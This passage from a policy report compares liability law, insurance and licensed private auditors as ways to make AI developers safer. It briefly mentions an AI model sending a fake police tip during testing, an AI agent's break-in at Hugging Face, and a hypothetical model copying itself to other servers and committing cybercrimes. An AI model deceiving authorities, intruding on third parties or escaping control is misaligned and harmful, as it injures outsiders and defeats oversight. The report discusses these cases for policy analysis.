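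By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that no change to the liability rules would be enough. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating risks properly. There is some evidence against the strongest form of his argument, which is about incentives. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, even though AI companies already faced many lawsuits. But no one can learn from such disclosures which tests a company decided not to run.

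### Weil and Frazier on state liability

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations. Kevin Frazier, an AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas at Austin's law school, supported it. According to Weil, Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers. He thought it was too early to rely on tort law while norms around AI were still forming, and he doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to apply it consistently.

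Weil argued that the same uncertainty favours liability. A regulator has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, which is hard when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. Under liability, a company that believes its model is safe can release it before the disagreement is settled, and it pays for the harm if it is wrong. Weil also thought that limited government expertise favoured strict liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the companies that understand the technology. He argued that strict liability creates no compliance steps that could vary from state to state.

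Frazier's doubts about judges apply mainly to negligence, where a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Weil's argument is stronger for ordinary accidents under strict liability, though states could still disagree about who counts as the developer and which losses it must cover. His plan for catastrophes is more vulnerable because it requires a court to estimate the chance of catastrophe, on which experts disagree. In the worked example, lowering the jury's estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million would cut punitive damages from $10 billion to $100 million. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill, which left states free to write liability laws.

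### European law from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or a remote server. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. If the company refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

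The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position. It also wouldn't help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, because it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

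The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rejected applicant therefore still depends on national law and EU discrimination rules.

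### The chatbot cases and the AI LEAD Act

The best-known American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court held that the chatbot app could be a product, and that her claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases on undisclosed terms. The ruling made it easier for later claimants to get past the first stage of a lawsuit, but it didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

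*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar issues about ChatGPT. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the teenager had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms. Causation is especially hard to prove in these cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, with some exceptions. In November 2025, the family of Zane Shamblin also sued OpenAI, in Los Angeles. By August 2026, Axios had counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance.

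The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether AI is a product by classifying AI systems as products. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, parents could then sue an AI company as they can sue the maker of a defective toy. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, lists design defects, failure to warn and broken warranties among the grounds for a claim. The bill would also make developers strictly liable for some unreasonably dangerous defects. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could all sue.

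Under proposed federal legislation, a business that uses someone else's AI system would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The solvency requirement keeps claimants from being left with only a bankrupt developer to sue.

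### When the victim is a stranger

The families in the chatbot cases are suing over harm to people who used the product. Weil argues that liability matters more for harm to people who don't use it, since a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor. American law also protects these outsiders least. Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in, so product law is a poor fit for the incident. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but courts usually don't award damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion. Ramakrishnan would change that rule for cases in which a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

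Two proposals from autumn 2026 address this gap. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that keeps a version of the negligence test, making developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability could be criminal as well as civil and would extend to the companies operating the agents. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan's draft drops the negligence test, and Stanciuc notes that developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

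The Future of Life Institute also wants strict liability, but only for catastrophic harm. Its model bill of July 2026 would make frontier developers liable for such harm without proof of a defect, and would rule out the defence that a model "acted on its own". But developers are least likely to be able to pay for harm on that scale, and the bill wouldn't cover an incident as small as the Hugging Face break-in. A companion bill would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

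Congress has passed none of the federal proposals, and any it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they are preparing legislation on company liability and independent testing of advanced models. President Trump could veto it, but his administration has argued that liability works better than new rules, so a liability bill would be harder for him to reject than a licensing law.

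## Can insurers police AI developers?

When a court orders a company to pay damages, its insurer usually pays, and by some estimates liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to tort victims. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them, and unlike a court, it can act before anyone is hurt. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" hope insurers could do much of a licensing agency's work, and do it carefully because they lose money when they misjudge a risk.

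### How insurance can make a client safer or more careless

An insurer can charge more for risky practices, inspect the client's work, require certain safeguards, make the client pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to sell a policy. American car insurers go further and jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and develops safer designs, but insurers rarely cooperate like this.

On the other hand, a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose the developer in the liability example, whose release could cause a $1 billion accident, buys full cover. The figures are invented and exclude the insurer's costs and profit.

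| Precautions | Cost | Expected harm | Developer's total if the premium equals expected harm | Developer's total if the premium is always $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $30 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Standard tests | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Tests and a month's work on safeguards | $12 million | $2 million | $14 million | $22 million |

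The developer does the extra month's work only if that lowers its premium. With a flat premium, it skips the work, and the insurer would lose money and have to raise the premium to $30 million. That would keep the insurer solvent but still give the developer no reason to be careful.

Whether insurance makes a developer safer depends on what it would have done uninsured. A rich developer that expected to pay the $1 billion itself would have done the extra work anyway, so a premium that accurately reflects its risk changes nothing, and a flat premium makes it less careful. A judgment-proof developer, which has too little money to pay damages, would have taken no precautions. Insurance makes that developer safer only if the premium is accurate and the law requires it to buy cover.

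*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) builds a general framework on this comparison. In this framework, insurers reduce harm only if their prevention work outweighs the carelessness that insurance creates, which is possible only where something was already making companies less careful than they should be. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and would probably gain from a law requiring it. Two research organisations supported the study, and AIUC did not fund it.

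### Why Trout would insure catastrophes that hurt strangers

Trout classifies accidents by who is harmed and how large the harm is. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice causes a small product accident. A catastrophe is a rare accident that costs more than $100 million. A model could cause one for people who never bought anything from the developer if it copied itself to other servers during testing and committed several major cybercrimes before anyone shut it down.

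Insurers can add little when the harm falls on a developer's customers, because unhappy customers can leave, as Weil also argued. People who aren't customers don't have that option, and several things make developers neglect rare disasters in particular. People tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. Managers often leave within a few years. Safety research costs a lot up front and rivals can copy the results, while the race for market share draws money towards other work. A disaster at one company could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, but the careless company would bear only part of that loss.

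Insurers are better placed to take such risks seriously. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, so they have to plan for losses expected once in 200 years. Developers that buy insurance must pay for the risk of a remote disaster this year, through their premiums. An insurer that covers several rivals also has no stake in which of them wins.

Trout previously argued, as Gabriel Weil does, that the main problem was developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. He drops that view in the 2025 paper. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Insurance would therefore add relatively little to what those companies could pay, though it would matter much more for a start-up.

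The argument is mostly theoretical, and Trout doesn't estimate how large the benefit would be. Some supporting evidence comes from oil drilling, where the economist Judson Boomhower found that compulsory insurance improved environmental outcomes. The framework covers only accidents, because a developer can't insure itself against harm it causes on purpose. No insurer could pay for human extinction either, but Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely.

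### The disappointment of cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from past claims which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their policies every year, much faster than the government could write rules.

The market grew but didn't deliver this, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), by insurance law professor Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. They found that most cyber insurers set prices by a client's revenue and industry, much like the flat premium in the table. Insurers ask dozens of questions about security but seldom check the answers in depth. A company can truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code sent to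 a phone) even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts.

Insurers also lacked good data. Victims kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers and led them to raise prices sharply. Some insurers may have avoided collecting details of incidents because people suing their clients might obtain the records. In 2022, ten years after the meeting, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

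Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* views the same history more favorably, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be true, because Schwarcz and Wolff show that insurers fell far short of what officials had hoped for but don't measure how many breaches insurance prevented.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as hard to insure as cyber risk. Companies have little reason to publicise AI failures, and even developers disagree about how to make a model secure. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so a single fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's clients at once. Insurers might find some AI failures easier to predict from past data, because AI systems also fail by accident, whereas cyber incidents are nearly always deliberate attacks. But Schwarcz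 and Wolff think AI is changing too fast for that to help much. They want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers.

### Nuclear power, where insurance came with a licence

Nuclear insurance has a better record. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owner of an American nuclear plant can owe the public after an accident, and requires owners to insure up to that limit. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (the NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants) describes three layers of money:

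- $500 million of private insurance for each site
- up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the pool, which their owners pay only if an accident uses up the first layer
- a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor

In billions of dollars, that comes to

0.5 + 95 × 0.158 + 95 × 0.0079 ≈ 16.3.

If the money runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy for nuclear power, while supporters reply that victims get money they might not receive, or would receive later, through ordinary lawsuits. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania supports the second point. Insurers had $140 million available and advanced living expenses to evacuated families. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs.

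Insurance that pays victims promptly may still fail to prevent accidents. The plant's owner already had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, when the accident happened. Trout finds that the pool made a real effort to monitor its clients, but nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without it. The second layer of cover, which Congress added in 1975, gave every owner a financial stake in the others' safety, but the owners didn't set up a serious system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island.

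In that system, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects and grades plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), sells only to the institute's members and uses the inspections in setting premiums. The institute once leaked damaging information to the NRC that got two top executives at a plant owner fired.

The mutual is the best example of insurers acting as regulators, but unlike Trout's plan for AI, it insures owners against damage to their own plants. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover per site. A meltdown that harms the neighbours also wrecks the reactor, so preventing damage to the plant helps protect the public. An AI agent could do billions of dollars of damage to strangers without damaging its developer's data centres.

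The nuclear system also works alongside licensing. Leaking to the NRC worked because the NRC could close the plant, and Trout considers the agency's power to revoke licences an important backup when pressure from other owners fails.

### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

Until recently, most businesses relied on ordinary insurance policies that didn't mention AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology policy might pay for a software failure. Insurers are now removing some of that cover.

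In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced several exclusions for generative AI. One of these, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to policies on products and completed work and removes cover for any injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broader, optional form for general liability policies. The form's definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code.

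The broader form has begun to appear on policies, according to *What construction companies should know* by the insurance broker Gallagher, which warns builders that they could lose cover for losses involving AI tools they use for scheduling, design or site safety. Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in August that more insurers were preparing to exclude AI. A blanket exclusion doesn't reward good practice, because careful and careless companies both lose their cover. It does remove moral hazard, since both then pay for their own accidents.

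Specialist insurers are selling some of the missing cover. Armilla AI (2026) raised the limit on its AI liability policy to $25 million per organisation in January. In February it launched a joint product with the insurer Chaucer that combines at least $25 million of AI cover with $10 million for cyber and technology losses. The AI part covers wrong outputs, poor performance and the actions of AI agents when there has been no cyber event, according to Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI*. These limits are small compared with the losses that worry regulators.

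| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $25 million | Armilla's limit for one organisation |
| $1 billion | Damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53 |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| $16 billion | American nuclear liability pool |
| $20 billion | Trout's estimate of the most cover one company can buy |

Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that larger conventional policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

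In the prospectus for its public share sale, filed in October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover a severe incident. Companies list almost every imaginable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The copyright settlement is better evidence of a gap in cover, because that loss has already happened and Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of it, according to Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO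 filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

### One insurer for a few developers

Trout doesn't expect the market to close this gap by itself. The paper recommends a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine accidents, for which insurers already compete. The law would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. It would also bar pure captives, insurers that cover only their parent company, because a developer with one would in effect be insuring and inspecting itself.

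This design answers part of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism that insurers competing for customers in a growing market tend to save money on technical expertise. A single insurer has no rival to undercut it, and with only a few very large clients it can afford to study each one. If a developer bought $10 billion of cover for an annual premium of 1%, or $100 million, a $5 million inspection would use only 5% of the premium. A cyber insurer that charges a small business a few thousand dollars can afford little more than a questionnaire to assess the risk.

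With only five clients, the insurer would collect $500 million a year in premiums, so one full payout would consume 20 years of income. It would need outside backing or a promise from its clients to pay more after an accident, as in the nuclear pool's second layer. It would also have to set the 1% rate with almost no record of past catastrophes.

The law would have to make developers liable as well. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability, since an insurer has no reason to prevent losses it won't have to pay for. For example, an insurer might have gained little from preventing the Hugging Face break-in, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses.

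If a developer could not legally operate without insurance, the insurer's refusal to cover it would stop it as effectively as a refused licence. Some objections to licensing would then apply to the insurer. Established developers that controlled a mutual insurer could set terms a new competitor couldn't meet. A company that was refused cover might get no written reasons or right of appeal unless the law required them.

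## Can private auditors do the work of a licensing agency?

Several proposals would have governments license private auditors, who would do most of the work of examining AI developers. Unlike an insurer, an auditor usually loses nothing when a client's model causes harm, so the law has to give it some other reason to be strict.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, worked out the idea in detail. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They think governments are too slow to turn goals such as fair hiring into technical tests. Industry bodies can write the tests, but nobody elected them to decide what is fair or how much risk the public should accept. Hadfield and Clark would therefore divide the work:

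- The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
- Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, get a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
- AI companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later.
- The government checks the regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

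A private regulator would have more power than an ordinary auditor, since the government could authorise it to impose requirements and collect fines. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all of them would have to achieve the required outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would attract investment in better tools. For example, a regulator of driverless cars might take data straight from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot driving that makes accidents more likely.

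They also applied the plan to frontier models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license those companies on the general principle that their tests should give "high confidence" that attackers using the best known methods couldn't get such help. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and could replace the principle with specific measurements as the science improved.

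One regulator could serve several countries. In another of their examples, a maker of facial recognition software gains access to Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates by passing one regulator's statistical tests, although each country sets its own targets for treating demographic groups alike.

The plan works best when bad outcomes are common enough to count. A government can compare accident rates across driverless fleets, but it can't compare rates of catastrophe. Suppose two private regulators each oversee five developers for ten years, which makes 50 developer-years each. Under the good regulator, a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Under the bad one, the chance is 1 in 100. The chances that each regulator finishes the decade with a clean record are

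- good regulator: 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%
- bad regulator: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

The bad regulator allows ten times the risk but will probably still look perfect. The government would therefore have to judge its methods instead of its results, which takes expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that their plan would reduce the need for government experts but not remove it. They also concede that there may not be enough business to keep several regulators competing if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to that situation.

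### Ball's version: certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball's 2025 proposal would make the system voluntary. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could ask one of them to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its users' misuse of its models. It would remain liable under civil rights and consumer protection law, so certification wouldn't protect the maker of a biased hiring tool from discrimination claims. The protection also might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer had misused a model.

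Developers gain most from a safe harbour like this when the certifier demands least. In the liability example, a developer's release could lead to a $1 billion accident. Suppose that accident would be a criminal's misuse of the model. Under strict liability, the developer's cheapest option is to spend $12 million on precautions and face $2 million in expected damages, for a total of $14 million. The table compares two certifiers, ignoring their fees.

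| What the certifier requires | Cost of precautions | Expected harm to others | What the developer saves by being certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | $5 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| Standard tests and a month's work on safeguards | $12 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The developer would pay up to $9 million for the lenient certificate and only $2 million for the strict one. Under the lenient certificate, the public would bear five times as much expected harm and victims couldn't sue over it. If courts ask only whether the developer ran the standard tests, as Weil expects, neither certificate would be worth buying, because $5 million of tests would already protect the developer.

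Ball knew about this danger, and his proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom" and government oversight of the certifiers. He also wanted several bodies to try different approaches because nobody yet knows which works best. But a voluntary system, like liability, has the least effect on the developer that most underestimates its own risks.

### What happened to California's SB 813

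Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored a California bill on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises to assess AI. The 2025 draft of the bill, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, resembled Ball's plan. A developer sued over an injury could use certification as a defence.

By June 2026 the bill no longer included the defence. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, describes a bill built around a new state commission. The commission would have written two sets of standards, one for obeying state law and a stricter one for following the best current practice. The committee proposed several amendments, including one that would make an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

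The analysis gives no reason for dropping the defence, but it suggests why auditing bills kept failing in California. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, lost an annual audit requirement before it passed, and at least three other bills lost similar requirements or failed. In a letter about a related bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". There were no agreed procedures, and no professional body could discipline a bad auditor. The committee didn't draw this connection, but if auditing was too undeveloped for the state to require it, it was probably also too undeveloped for an auditor's certificate to defeat an injured person's claim.

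The Chamber also objected to the commission, doubting that seven people could know enough about AI in fields from health care to finance. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September has no commission. Its text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must publish its criteria for recognising IVOs by 1 January 2028. The main terms are modest:

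- No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.
- An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- The assessed company may not control the IVO, and the agency must have procedures to suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.
- In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive.

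A developer that is sued can therefore tell the jury about its audit, but the claimant can argue that the auditor missed the danger. The 2025 defence could have defeated the claim outright. The final law also does not make a developer liable merely for failing to meet one of the published standards.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, says the law takes effect on 1 January and calls it the first of its kind in the nation. An IVO sends its first annual report at least 12 months after the state recognises it, so if the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the legislature may see no reports until 2029. The reports will cover the IVO's methods and funding, but the IVO need not say in them whether any particular model is safe.

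Other states have also started cautiously. Connecticut has a pilot programme under SB 5, and Virginia chose to do a study. TechNet, an industry group, complained that such schemes, together with a proposal in Ohio, could leave companies with incompatible ideas of best practice to follow. Hadfield and Clark's answer would be for states to recognise the same auditors.

Illinois took a firmer approach with SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026. The bill requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors every year and publish summaries of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The audits check whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass by following it fully.

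### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act goes further by addressing whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows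 the framework. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO.

The IVO can see unredacted records at any time, which would be a considerable improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, where OpenAI set the terms. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, although the Secretary can renew a final order after a new written finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing and then go to court. These are among the protections Anthropic lacked in June.

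The IVO has to decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion of benefits could pass with a 4% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $40 billion. Most people would probably want a stricter limit. The IVO would also need the sort of probability estimate that makes Weil's punitive damages hard to calculate.

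A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only basis for the office is a single line in the bill's definitions. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. Such a channel matters for auditing because employees may know about test results that nobody showed the auditor.

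In November, Trahan proposed revisions that would have the government assign evaluators to developers, give those evaluators independent access, and allow orders to correct faults. These orders would fill a gap in the July text, whose emergency powers apply only when catastrophe is imminent. The July text would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, but the version that Hashim and colleagues described in December would leave stronger state laws in force.

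| Scheme | Must a developer take part? | What does it gain from a good report? | Who can stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Compliance with the law | The private regulator, if the government gives it that power |
| Ball | No | Protection from suits over users' misuse | Nobody new |
| California's SB 813 | No | Evidence to show a court | Nobody new |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, if large | Compliance with the law | Nobody new |
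| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, if large or very large | Compliance with the law | The Secretary of Commerce |

Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors do the examining and the government keeps the power to refuse. This is close to a licensing system, except that the developer can release its model unless someone objects.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

If developers choose and pay their auditors, they may choose the ones least likely to cause trouble. An auditor with only two large clients would lose about half its income if one of them left. SB 813's ban on paying for a particular result doesn't solve this, since a disappointed client can pay the full fee and hire another auditor the next year.

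Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. Companies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the seller of a security usually pays for its rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank packaging home loans into securities could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire whichever offered the best rating. American rules also let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, which increased demand for them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

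Another cause, besides shopping, was that the agencies badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. An honest agency that made the same mistake would have given many of the same ratings. While prices rose, hardly any of the securities failed, so careless ratings looked as good as careful ones. An auditor of catastrophic AI risk could have the same kind of clean record for years.

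Hadfield and Clark blame weak oversight for the bad ratings. The rating agencies were largely shielded from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them. Congress passed a law on supervising them in 2006, but it came too late to prevent most of the bad ratings. Hadfield and Clark also cite aviation as a warning, because regulators relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX.

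A company's incentive to look for a lenient auditor depends on how much it gains from a good report. A triple-A rating let a bank sell a security to buyers who would otherwise have refused it. An audit under SB 813 gives a developer only evidence for a future lawsuit, so developers have little reason to hire an auditor at all, let alone look for a lenient one. Companies do sometimes accept audits that the law doesn't require, as they promised in their September accord with the White House. Ball's legal protection and the FRONTIER Act's compulsory assessments would give developers much stronger reasons to hire auditors and to look for lenient ones.

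### Revoking licences, assigning auditors and suing them

Revoking a bad auditor's recognition is the most common remedy. Suppose a lenient auditor earns an extra $10 million from a client that would otherwise leave, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profit. If c is the chance that the government discovers the leniency and revokes the licence, honesty pays when

c × $50 million > $10 million,

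which means that c has to be above 20%. The FRONTIER Act raises the stakes by making revocation compulsory if models that an IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to carry it out. That gives auditors a strong reason to put bad news in writing.

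It is hard to get c above 20% when catastrophes are rare. Officials could secretly repeat some of an auditor's tests, or plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the auditor finds it. Hadfield and Clark add that rival auditors would have a reason to expose cheating. But if there are only three qualified auditors, a government may hesitate to close one. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four, and large companies had fewer auditors to choose from.

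Assigning auditors addresses shopping for lenient ones more directly, because a developer can't reward leniency if it doesn't choose the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

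This is better evidence than any other remedy has, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from a frontier model. A second team can check a chimney reading by taking another sample, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist.

Paying auditors centrally may matter as much as assigning them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they wouldn't depend financially on any one developer. Neither measure removes personal ties in such a small field. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and many of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or may want to. If an auditor is drawn at random from three, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting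 the worst one. An official who chose the auditor could match the auditor's skills to the model, but could also send the harshest one to a company the government disliked.

The remaining option is to let victims sue an auditor that missed a danger it should have found. The auditor would then have something to lose, as an insurer does. But an auditor with $20 million in assets could pay even less of the damages from a $1 billion accident than the developer it audits could, so it would need insurance, and insurers are already wary of AI.

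Auditors may also refuse to work. In July 2010 Congress exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the official documents for new securities. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote them. Rules for some asset-backed securities required the documents to include the ratings, so Ford's lending arm couldn't go ahead with a sale. Within days the Securities and Exchange Commission said it wouldn't enforce the requirement. If a law required AI companies to get audits but exposed the auditors to unlimited damages, auditors could refuse too. Capping damages at several times the audit fee would keep more auditors in business while still making a careless audit unprofitable.

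## Do customers, investors and public promises make developers safer?

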